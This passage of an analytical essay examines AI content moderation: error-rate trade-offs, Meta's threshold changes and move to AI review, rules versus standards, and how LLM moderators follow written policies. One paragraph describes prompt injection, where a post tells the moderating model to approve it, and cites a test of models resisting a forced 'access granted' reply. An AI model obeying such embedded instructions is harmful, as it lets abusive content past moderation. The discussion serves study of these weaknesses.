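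### Two settings for ten million posts

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are violations. Setting A catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted posts. Setting B catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.02%. The system removes everything it flags.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
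| Wrongful removals | 49,950 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

Setting A wrongly removes only one permitted post in 200, but about 85% of its removals are wrongful. Permitted posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so even this small error rate produces more removals than the violations do.

Moving from B to A catches 3,000 more violations and causes 47,952 more wrongful removals, or about 16 for each extra violation caught. So A is better only if one missed violation is at least as bad as about 16 wrongful removals. The formula gives the same answer. If A and B are two thresholds on the same classifier, A removes everything B removes plus another 50,952 posts, of which 5.9% are violations. When *L* is 16 times *R*, the break-even probability is 1/17, which is also 5.9%.

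Most people would say that missing a post that tells readers to attack a named family tonight is much worse than making 16 wrongful removals. They would probably say that missing a crude insult is much less bad than making 16 wrongful removals. How many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed violation is a moral judgment. More test data can't settle it, because they would only give a better count of the mistakes. A platform makes this judgment even if nobody writes it down. An engineer who picks B because its F1 is higher has decided, in effect, that a missed violation is less bad than 16 wrongful removals.

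### Meta raises its thresholds

Meta made this kind of choice publicly in January 2025, when Zuckerberg (2025) announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that its filters would need much higher confidence before removing content. He called this a tradeoff, in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts. The filters would also focus on illegal and high-severity content instead of scanning for every kind of violation, and Meta would generally wait for a user to report anything less serious. This fits the formula reasonably well, because a minor violation has a low *L*, which justifies a high threshold, and a report is further evidence that raises *p*.

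Under the old settings, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those actions may have been wrong, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). That estimate leaves out action against large spam attacks. Even at two million removals a day, it would mean at least 200,000 daily mistakes.

Meta turned off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the reduction as more than 75%.

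Over the first quarter, prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content, barely changed for most policies. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of more than a quarter. Meta attributed this partly to more sharing of such content and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. So the tradeoff Zuckerberg described appeared, at least for graphic violence. But these figures don't provide a ratio like the 16 in the example, because Meta didn't publish how many extra violations it missed for each wrongful removal it avoided.

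Meta also changed its rules in January 2025, which makes the figures harder to interpret. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. Some of that fall must come from the narrower rules. A post that Meta used to remove and now permits is no longer a violation, so leaving it up doesn't count as a miss or add to prevalence. People who read such posts may still find Facebook nastier. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Prevalence could still be steady by Meta's measure if the group and Meta define "hateful" differently.

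How large an error rate looks also depends on what it is a share of. Social Media Today reports that Meta put its precision for the third quarter of 2025 above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so up to about one in eight Instagram removals was wrongful. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports a far smaller figure: Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content published. Setting B in the example would also fall below 0.1% by that measure, although a quarter of its removals are wrongful. Meta's users publish hundreds of billions of items, so 0.1% could still mean more than 100 million mistakes.

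Social Media Today also rightly points out that a company that removes much less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment hasn't improved. Precision is therefore a better measure, but it averages obvious violations together with doubtful ones. A system can be right about 90% of its removals and still be wrong about most of those just above its threshold, which are the only removals that a small change in the threshold would affect.

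### Newer AI and the 13% figure

Raising the removal threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A more accurate model can reduce both, and Meta promised such an improvement in March 2026. In early tests described by Meta (2026), more advanced AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems would work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Meta said it would deploy them once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. Someone would still have to set a threshold for the more accurate model, but could choose from better trade-offs between the two kinds of error.

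Meta has shifted content review to AI quickly. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta aims to have AI do more than 90% of review work for some types of content by the end of the year.

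In November 2026 Meta told the Guardian that its newer systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations (statement reproduced in Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If the tests were fair, this is real progress, because a higher threshold alone could not have produced both improvements. But 13% is far below the 60% that Meta reported for sexual solicitation. If the two tests are comparable, the systems must do much worse on some other policies, and may do worse than people on a few.

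Meta was responding to concerns raised by its own employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes Aisha Down's Guardian report, in which one employee describes "skeleton teams" that had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to Bot Mutiny's fuller account, *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), the employees said that the AI struggles with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removes posts that should stay up. They also said that users now have fewer ways to get a mistake fixed.

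The employees are anonymous and have seen colleagues lose their jobs, while Meta has spent heavily on the systems it is praising. Neither side has published data that would settle the matter. But they don't necessarily contradict each other, as these invented counts of wrongful removals show:

| | Human reviewers | New system |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 47 |
| Other languages | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

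The new system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in languages other than English. Meta could honestly report the overall improvement while an employee who works on Arabic or Amharic sees worse results. Covering the languages of 98% of people online doesn't rule this out, because a model can process a language and still fail to recognize jokes in it.

An average also counts every mistake equally. Wrongly removing a duplicate advertisement counts the same as wrongly suspending a journalist's account in the week of an election, though *R* is much larger for the suspension. The total doesn't show whether 87 people lost one post each or one person lost 87.

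Mistakes by software are also less independent than mistakes by people. A model that misclassifies a slang word can remove every post containing it, in every country, before anyone notices, whereas a reviewer who misunderstands the word misjudges only some of the posts in one queue. One of the employees similarly said that mistakes can happen at greater scale because automated systems work faster. Appeals may not catch these errors. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI, and a second model with the same flaw will uphold the first one's mistake.

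There is little evidence that this is already happening on a large scale. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, documented 210 account takedown incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. As Bot Mutiny points out, these are the group's own counts, and nobody has established how many of the incidents involved AI. Meta says it made most of the takedowns in Brazil, one of the countries the group tracked, to comply with court orders or electoral rules.

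The employees had brought up Meta's restrictions on posts by Palestinians in late 2023. Meta replied that since 2022 it had been carrying out the recommendations of a human rights review, including a system that sends each post to the moderators most likely to understand its Arabic dialect. This remedy is sensible, but it works only while Meta employs moderators who understand the dialect.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board think the newer AI could bring real benefits if it does what Meta hopes, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. But they warn that such systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they want Meta to publish test results that show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.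 Those results would be better evidence than another average of whether the employees are right, although measuring error rates for each language takes large samples of labelled posts.

### Douek's case for choosing error rates

*Governing Online Speech*, by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021), gives the best-known argument for treating moderation as a choice between error rates. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, not counting spam and fake accounts. Courts get speech cases wrong even with months to consider each one, so a company making over a million such decisions a day will make a very large number of mistakes. Hiring more moderators or improving the software won't prevent this, because software also makes mistakes, though different ones from people. At any given level of technical performance, missing fewer violations usually means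 removing more innocent posts.

Platforms therefore choose which way to err, whether they admit it or not. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its automated systems then blocked volunteers sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Newspapers rightly reported both as failures, but any ban on that scale will produce both kinds of error. Douek therefore thinks critics should ask what error rates are acceptable and which kind of error Facebook should prefer.

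Even when everyone agrees that content is abhorrent, someone must choose between missing some of it and wrongly flagging other material. When the internet company Cloudflare gave its customers a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse, it had to decide how close a match should count. Too strict a setting would miss images, and too loose a setting would overwhelm investigators with false reports. Cloudflare let each website choose its own setting. Legislators also choose between these errors, even if they never mention them. A law that gives platforms an hour to remove something pushes them towards wrongful removal.

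A serious moral objection to the threshold formula is that it uses benefits to some people to justify a loss to others. When Facebook blocks a volunteer's appeal for masks, the volunteer gains nothing from the thousands of scams that the same filter caught. If free expression is a right, this looks like the kind of exchange that a right is supposed to prevent. Douek connects the objection with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who described rights as "trumps" and thought that weighing a right against other interests amounts to denying it. American constitutional law reflects a similar view, and generally favors letting harmful speech through over silencing anyone wrongly.

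Douek replies that no legal system guarantees anyone an accurate decision. Rules about evidence, burdens of proof and court budgets all affect how many mistakes a system makes and who suffers from them. The American approach is itself a choice about error, and it puts nearly all the risk on people whom speech might harm. She also cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued that a procedure designed to tolerate some mistakes often makes fewer in the long run than one designed to make none. Weighing speech against other interests doesn't require giving it a low weight, so a platform that cares a great deal about wrongful removals can set *R* very high.

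She doesn't think a good average excuses everything. In August 2020 a militia used a Facebook event to call on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Zuckerberg called the failure to remove the militia's page an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, accounting for 66% of all event reports that day. Douek regards this as a failure of the system, which Facebook could pass off as bad luck because outsiders knew little about how it worked. She wants platforms to disclose their error rates, give people stronger procedural protection against heavier penalties, and consider withdrawing a feature, such as live video, if they can't moderate it with an acceptable number of mistakes. She declines to propose a mathematical formula, so *R*/(*R* + *L*) is more precise than anything she defends.

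Her reply defeats the demand for a system that never wrongs anyone, but it is less successful against a complaint about who gets wronged. People can reasonably accept a small risk of wrongful removal if everyone bears roughly the same risk and benefits from a platform with fewer scams and threats. Someone who writes in a dialect that the model often misinterprets bears a much higher risk on every post, and may also get less protection from abuse in that dialect. A low overall error rate gives that person no reason to accept the arrangement. A platform could cap the rate of wrongful removals separately for each language and use human reviewers wherever the model can't stay under the cap. This would cost more than minimising the total number of mistakes, and it might let more violations through.

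## Why moderation rules cannot settle every case in advance

Some rules leave open whether a particular post breaks them. A moderator could know everything about such a post and its author and still have to decide what the rule ought to cover. The threshold calculation doesn't fit these posts because it treats the answer as settled but unknown.

### Rules, standards and the penumbra

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because drivers know in advance what it forbids and a police officer with a radar gun can enforce it without judging how well someone drove. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and somebody has to decide afterwards what was reasonable on that road in that weather. Rules are predictable but crude. The speed limit applies even to someone rushing a dying passenger to hospital, and it permits driving at 49 in thick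 fog, when that speed is dangerous.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice between rules and standards depends partly on how often they will be applied. A good rule takes a lot of effort to work out, but only once, while a standard takes effort every time anyone applies it. Rules are therefore worth writing when the same question comes up very often, as it does in moderation. This helps to explain why platforms give frontline reviewers black-and-white instructions, and why their policies are so long. Majumdar and colleagues classify 21,288 words of Meta's policy as details of enforcement and only 3,156 as the rationale.

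Adding detail to a rule doesn't remove the need for judgment. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in 1958, using a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. A dictionary can't settle the doubtful cases, so whoever applies the rule has to consider what it should cover. The council can add "including bicycles", but that leaves tricycles in doubt. Hart thought lawmakers could never avoid this problem, because they use general words about a future they can't fully foresee.

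Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, replied that even the core depends on what the rule is for. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller's example is closer to the problems of automated moderation than Hart's, because many bad removals involve posts that fit the wording of a prohibition, such as a photograph of a breast with a tumour where photographs of breasts are banned.

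### "Demeaning" and "gratuitous"

Some policy terms need a moral judgment before anyone can apply them. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes the definition of hate used by Llama Guard 3, which covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. To demean people is to treat them as having a lower standing than they are entitled to, so a moderator needs a view about what they are entitled to. For example, some readers will find a post arguing that women should not be priests demeaning because it denies women an equal standing in the church. Others, who believe that men and women have different roles and equal dignity, will not, even if they agree with the first group on every fact about the post.

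The word "gratuitous" raises a similar problem. Violence in a video is gratuitous if there is more of it than the video's purpose warrants, so the moderator has to identify the purpose and then decide how much violence it justifies. Forty seconds of a man dying may be necessary in evidence of a war crime and gratuitous in an advertisement for a game.

Policy writers can replace a subjective word with a description of something visible, such as "exposed internal organs". Reviewers will then agree more often, but the new wording also covers videos of surgery. If the writers add an exception for medical videos, someone must decide whether it applies to a clip of a botched operation that a user posted as a joke.

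Meta defines slurs by a general standard, as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" against people with a protected characteristic, and turns that standard into a rule by compiling a list of slurs for each market. The Polish word in Confederation's campaign meme was not on the list. Meta had considered adding it in 2023 but judged it historically neutral and feared wrongful removals of similar words. A majority of the Oversight Board wanted it added, citing the Polish Language Council's 2020 guidance that the word is pejorative and the objections of Black-led groups in Poland. The minority accepted that people may find the word offensive, but wanted clearer evidence that it *inherently* creates such an atmosphere. They disagreed largely about how offensive a word must be to count as a slur, which a better dictionary would not have settled.

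### When the same words do different things

A woman posts a message that a stranger sent her, including the slur in it, and adds, "I get one of these every day." She is repeating the slur to condemn it. Meta allows this, and it also allows listed slurs in news reports and when people use them about themselves. But these exceptions depend on the author's purpose, and a short post may give little evidence of it. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, people often report that Meta has removed posts condemning or mocking hate speech because its systems, and sometimes its reviewers, mistook them for hate speech. People can also exploit the exception for condemnation by spreading abuse while pretending to condemn it.

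Reclaimed slurs are harder, because their meaning can depend on who is speaking. Chance and Chang tested eight language models and an older classifier on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. No system agreed reliably with the community's judgments, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Models built for moderation had no clear advantage over general-purpose ones. Under Llama Guard 3's definition of hate, a friendly use of a reclaimed word within the group shouldn't count, because it demeans nobody.

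The test is harsh on some of the systems. Chance and Chang treated every flag from Llama Guard 3 as a label of "derogatory", although the model might have flagged the post for sexual content. They also asked the annotators to assume that each post's author belonged to the group. A moderator usually doesn't know this, and a platform that tried to find out would have to keep records of its users' race and sexuality. So some of these posts will remain ambiguous however good the model is, unless the author's history or the replies make the meaning clear.

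Satire often repeats or imitates what it attacks. A parody of a racist politician may contain only things the politician could have said, and it succeeds only if readers notice the exaggeration. A moderator who has never heard of the politician may see only a racist post.

A soldier may post a video of bodies after an air strike to boast about it, while a survivor posts the same file as evidence of a crime. If a platform adds the soldier's video to a bank of forbidden material, matching software will remove the survivor's copy too. This can be serious because people in a war zone may have few other ways of learning what is happening. Religion Unplugged's *Oversight Board Urges Meta To Address Information Gaps After Syria Case* describes a decision in which the Oversight Board asked Meta to reduce such information gaps during armed conflicts.

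### Breast cancer images and the police cartoon

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, with descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a classifier trained to identify nudity detected the post, and Facebook's systems removed it without human involvement. The systems had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", in Portuguese, at the top of the picture.

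Facebook's Community Standards explicitly permitted uncovered nipples for "breast cancer awareness", so this post was not a borderline case. The classifier correctly detected nipples, which are visible, but whether the exception applies depends on why the user posted the picture. If the system can't detect that purpose, the exception is of little use, however clearly it is written.

The written rules were also flawed. Instagram had its own guidelines, which mentioned mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but not breast cancer awareness, and the company hadn't told users that Facebook's standards took precedence. The Board therefore found that the rules failed the test of legality. Facebook restored the post in December, after the end of the awareness campaign the user had made it for.

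Meta promised to refine its models, partly by collecting more training examples. It also improved the detection of text in images. During 30 days in early 2023, the changes helped send to human review 2,500 posts that the old system would have removed. This progress did not end the wrongful removals. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more awareness posts that the company had wrongly removed under its nudity policy, including pictures of mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos.

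In the Colombian case, a user posted a cartoon of police violence that imitated the national police crest and carried the words "Baton and Kick". According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the cartoon had been wrongly added to a bank of images for criminal organisations, and Meta normally requires two reviewers to agree before adding an image to such a bank. In January 2022, sixteen months after the user's post, the software matched the cartoon to the bank and removed it without interpreting it. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against violence and incitement. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

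Of the 215 users who appealed removals of this image, 210 won. Their successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board took up the case. The original mistake therefore had more effect than 210 human judgments that the cartoon was acceptable. The Board did not criticize the clarity of the rules here. Meta needed a way for successful appeals to correct the bank. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* reports that the company later began testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals.

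### What to presume when the meaning is unclear

Meta forbids calling migrants sexual predators or violent criminals, but only if the accusation covers more than half of the group. It removes "most migrants are rapists" but allows "some migrants are rapists". Under unpublished internal guidance, reviewers are supposed to leave a post up if they can't tell how much of the group it refers to. This is why Meta left up the German post about "gang rape specialists".

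The line at one half depends on a proportion that ordinary speech often doesn't specify. Linguists call sentences such as "mosquitoes carry malaria" generics. People accept that sentence although most mosquitoes don't carry malaria, and they reject "books are paperbacks" even if most books are. Someone who writes "immigrants are gang rapists" may have no proportion in mind, in which case the reviewer can only apply the presumption.

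The Board's majority recommended reversing the presumption, so that Meta would remove such an attack unless the author had clearly limited it to less than half of the group. This seems a small burden, since an author could comply by adding the word "some". Meta could also warn people before removing their posts. Over twelve weeks in 2023, users whom Meta notified that a post might break the rules chose to delete it more than 20% of the time. The minority thought it unfair to make people explain their positions in this way. Meta agreed with the minority and refused to change the presumption. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) explains that a reversal would probably restrict legitimate speech.

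The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a sharper criticism by a former Meta employee who had supported the Board's work. The critic reads the German post as an argument that migration policy has let in more people who commit sexual crimes. In support, the critic cites German statistics that put the non-German share of gang rape suspects since 2015 at between 46% and 56%, while foreigners made up about 13% of the population or less. The critic argues that if Meta presumes the worst about unclear posts, it will inevitably remove a great deal of political speech, and adds that the Board has read feminist posts charitably in other cases.

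The statistics show that the charitable reading is possible, but not that the author intended it. They also don't bear on whether most immigrants are rapists, since a group can be heavily over-represented among suspects while almost none of its members are suspects. The charge of inconsistency is more serious. If the Board thinks that posts attacking migrants deserve a less generous reading than posts attacking men, it should say so in the rule and defend the difference.

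Hostile authors can also evade both presumptions easily, by leaving out "most" under Meta's or adding "some" under the Board's. A thousand posts saying that some immigrants are gang rapists could create much the same fear as posts without the word "some". The Board's presumption would mainly catch people who write carelessly, so it might cause many wrongful removals without protecting migrants very much.

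A better approach is to reduce the number of posts for which reviewers have to presume what the author meant. In a case about posts that called people of particular nationalities criminals, the Oversight Board suggested that reviewers look for clues, such as military uniforms, that could show the author was referring to a state's actions. It also asked for a written exception to the rule. Reviewers would still have to decide what to do when the clues conflict.

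### Specifying a judgment by examples or by text

A platform can instruct a moderation system with a written policy or with past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues compare the first method to civil law, which relies on codes, and the second to common law, which relies on precedents. Their best model did about equally well with either, but the methods are not necessarily interchangeable, because two systems with the same F1 score can make different mistakes.

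The wording of a rule is open to interpretation, and examples do not settle which of their features matter. Suppose a model learns from photographs of nipples that moderators removed and photographs of elbows that they kept. These examples do not show that a photograph's purpose matters. If the engineers add the pink breast cancer picture to the permitted group, the model may learn to allow pictures with a medical purpose, or it may learn to allow pink pictures. Common-law judges have an advantage because earlier judges gave reasons that identify the important facts, whereas a label records only the decision.

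Wu, Lu and Mou (*CARO*, 2026) try to supply something like those reasons. For each post in their training data, they retrieved similar labelled posts and had a large model write out a comparison. If the comparison led to the wrong label, the model had to revise it. They then trained a small model on the results, first to reproduce them and then to prefer reasoning by analogy. On a Chinese dataset with many ambiguous posts, the small model's average F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.89.

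Ordinary fine-tuning without the analogies reached 0.84, so the analogies account for only a modest part of the gain. The finished model also generates the cases it compares a post with instead of looking up real decisions, so a user who asked which precedent applied might get one that never happened. Wu and colleagues give "Every Indian person I know dances upon hearing music" as an example of a harmless sentence that another model wrongly called discriminatory. Some readers would find that label reasonable, since the sentence is a stereotype, though a friendly one.

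### Training a model to apply policies

Policy-reading models need examples too. To build Safety Reasoner, OpenAI gave a reasoning model policies and texts to label, and rewarded it for "mirroring correct judgments from human experts". When the model's answer matches the expert's, this kind of training makes similar reasoning more likely in the future. If the experts rarely found jokes about religion demeaning, the model will probably learn to treat such jokes leniently, even if nobody has written down what "demeaning" means.

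Labels therefore still affect how Safety Reasoner interprets whatever policy it receives. This is an improvement on a classifier, whose only source of policy is its labels, because a platform can override an unwanted interpretation by adding a definition. But the platform first has to notice the interpretation, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe who the experts were or where they disagreed.

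A model may also memorise the policies it trains on and apply them whatever the prompt contains. Chakrabarti and colleagues designed a method called Contradictory Example Training to make their small model, CoPE, interpret policies instead. They deliberately kept the training data unambiguous, which makes sense for teaching a model to follow instructions but gives it fewer borderline cases to learn from.

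OpenAI tested its models by giving them several policies at once, and counted an answer as correct only if the model matched the reference label under every policy. The table also gives F1 scores on two public datasets.

| Model | Every policy correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
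| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b is the share of texts on which it got every policy right, so the model may still have gotten most individual decisions right. A model that was right about each of five policies 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI didn't publish the number of policies, and errors on the same text are probably not independent, so nobody can calculate the accuracy on a single policy from this figure.

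Whether the measure is too strict depends on what the platform needs. A model that correctly identifies a post as a threat but wrongly labels it as harassment too fails the test, even though its answer would be right for a platform that only wanted to know whether to remove the post. A platform that tells users which rules they broke, or bases penalties on those rules, needs every label to be correct. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b, the model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, is more informative than the absolute score. Training on policy tasks raised the score by nearly 14 percentage points.

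### How wording changes the decisions

Writing a policy into a prompt makes moderation depend on details, such as formatting, that no policy writer would think of as policy. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this at Spotify on users' typed requests for playlists. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of a policy with nearly the same meaning. Accuracy was highest with a version that used headings and bullet points and lowest with a wordy one.

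Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%. Yet they led to different decisions on some of the same requests, because versions with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose each version gets 210 out of 1,000 posts wrong, and 150 of those are the same posts. Then 120 people get a correct decision under one version and a wrong one under the other. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would see no reason to prefer either version, but the choice would matter a great deal to those 120 people.

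GPT-4o-mini is old, and newer models may be more consistent. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95–96% of decisions stayed the same when they varied the amount of policy detail. But most posts are easy to judge, and the few decisions that change are likely to include many of the doubtful ones. Different models can also resolve the same doubt differently. When Gemma 4 labelled a post rude and another open model, Qwen 3.5, labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions, much as human lawyers disagree.

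A model's verdict can change when a policy is reworded, even if the policy's meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examines models that judge the behaviour of AI agents instead of posts. In one example, an agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the policy used the words "must not", and safe when it used "is prohibited from". One example can't show how common this is, but no reasonable interpretation of the policy explains the difference.

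A model should change its decision when the meaning of the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this by pairing the same image with two policies that require opposite answers, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy can't pass, because it will give the same answer twice. But adding definitions may not change a model's decisions. Chance and Chang found that explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use affected the models' justifications more than their decisions, so a policy writer who checked only the justifications might wrongly think the new definition had worked.

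*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the platform's policy is only one of several layers of instructions. The company that built the model has its own instructions, which take priority. The post can also contain instructions, such as a sentence telling the model to approve it. In a test by OpenAI, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against its system instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The test was of chat, not moderation, but a moderated post takes the same place in the model's input as the user's message.

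Policy writers may also start to write whatever rules models handle best. Palla and colleagues worry that this would favour simple rules over ones that depend on context, and compare the possible result to the American Television Code of the 1950s, which made local stations more alike. OpenAI's advice to avoid the word "usually", to take a small example, makes a policy easier to apply, but writers often use the word because they know that some cases deserve a different answer.

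### Flexibility and fair notice

One argument for flexible rules is that policy writers can't foresee every new kind of post. Another is that users evade filters by writing "unalive" for death and misspelling words they expect a filter to catch. In a Polish case described by the Oversight Board, a user posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with text about "curtains that hang themselves". Meta's systems missed the reference to suicide. The Board thought the policy was adequate and the enforcement was at fault. If the policy had only listed forbidden phrases, the post would not have broken it.

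Language models strengthen this case because they reduce the human work needed to apply a standard. Kaplow's reason for preferring rules at high volume is weaker if a model can consider the context of a million posts without a person reviewing each one.

The case against flexibility is that a vague standard gives power to whoever interprets it. A platform that bans "harmful" posts can remove criticism of its owner and claim to be enforcing its policy. Users also can't tell in advance what is safe to write, so cautious ones avoid subjects the platform would have allowed. This is why the legality test in Article 19 rules out "unfettered discretion" as well as secret rules.

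Prompts make the problem worse, because a platform can change one in seconds without telling anyone. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change and the reason for it. Publishing the prompt would do more for users, but Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators want to keep their prompts secret to make them harder to get around. Secrecy may slow evasion, but it also means honest users have to guess what is allowed.

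Neumann and colleagues also argue that a community loses something when a model takes over its hard cases, because volunteer moderators learn what their community thinks by arguing about those cases and revise the rules as a result. They conclude that models should only assist human decisions. This is convincing for a forum whose moderators know its members, but less so for a platform that makes over a million decisions a day, where people never discussed most posts.

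A platform can reduce the unfairness of a vague standard by publishing past decisions with reasons and letting users appeal to a person. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) reports that the Board had asked Meta to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity removals, and that Meta declined after assessing whether this was feasible.

How precise a rule needs to be should also depend on the penalty. Legal systems usually demand more precision from criminal laws than from civil ones, because the consequences are worse. A platform could similarly apply broad standards when it adds a label or a warning screen, and suspend accounts only for breaking rules that the user could have understood beforehand. This wouldn't protect people who disguise an attack to get it past a filter. The person who posted the joke about curtains, for example, had described themselves as transphobic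 in their profile, so they could hardly claim not to have known what it meant.

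## What agreement with human labels shows

The usual evidence that a moderation system works is a score for how often it matches human labels. Getting from a high score to the conclusion that the system moderates well takes three premises:

1. Each post has a correct decision under the policy.
2. The label on a post records that decision.
3. A system that matches the labels on a sample will make correct decisions on other posts.

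All three are nearly true of spam. They are much shakier for hate speech and harassment.

### Posts without a correct decision

Most posts have a correct decision, if only because most are harmless. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under detailed guidelines, and all three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. But only about 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, so there were more than nine times as many disputed tweets as hateful ones. Overall agreement was high mostly because neutral tweets are easy to recognise.

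A borderline post in the test set still gets a single label, with nothing to show that the decision was close. Suppose one post in ten could reasonably go either way, and the policy is no better than a coin toss for predicting the labels on those posts. A system that decided all the remaining posts correctly would score about 95%. To score 99%, it would have to learn the labellers' habits as well as the policy. When the rules support either outcome, counting disagreement with the label as an error understates how well the system applies the policy.

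### Why people label the same post differently

Suppose three annotators see this comment under a news report about a riot: "These animals should be in cages." Two label it allowed and one labels it hateful. The dissenter may have pressed the wrong key. The instructions may not explain whether insulting rioters counts as hate speech, so everyone had to guess. The annotators may have read the comment differently, with one taking "these animals" to mean the rioters and another the ethnic group that most of the rioters belong to. Or all three may agree about what the comment means and what the instructions require, but disagree about how degrading a comment must be before a platform should remove it.

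Of the reasons annotators disagree, only pressing the wrong key is plainly noise, and collecting more labels corrects for it. If each annotator slips on one post in ten, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong on only 2.8% of posts. Clearer instructions help when annotators are guessing, and showing the surrounding conversation helps when they read a comment differently. None of these measures resolves a difference in values. A hundred labels instead of three would give a more precise estimate of how many annotators hold each view, but would not establish which view is right.

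Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, studied where disagreements come from. Three annotators answered a series of questions about what Reddit comments implied, such as whom a comment was about and whether it described their behaviour or their nature. They later reviewed their answers for 47 English comments. Depending on the question, they had originally agreed on 34% to 82% of the comments, and they traced disagreement to a mistake on 2% to 21%. Often both answers were correct. For a comment about the earthquake in Turkey, one annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks and another recorded criticism of President Erdoğan, and the comment contained both. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that the annotators all accepted as valid.

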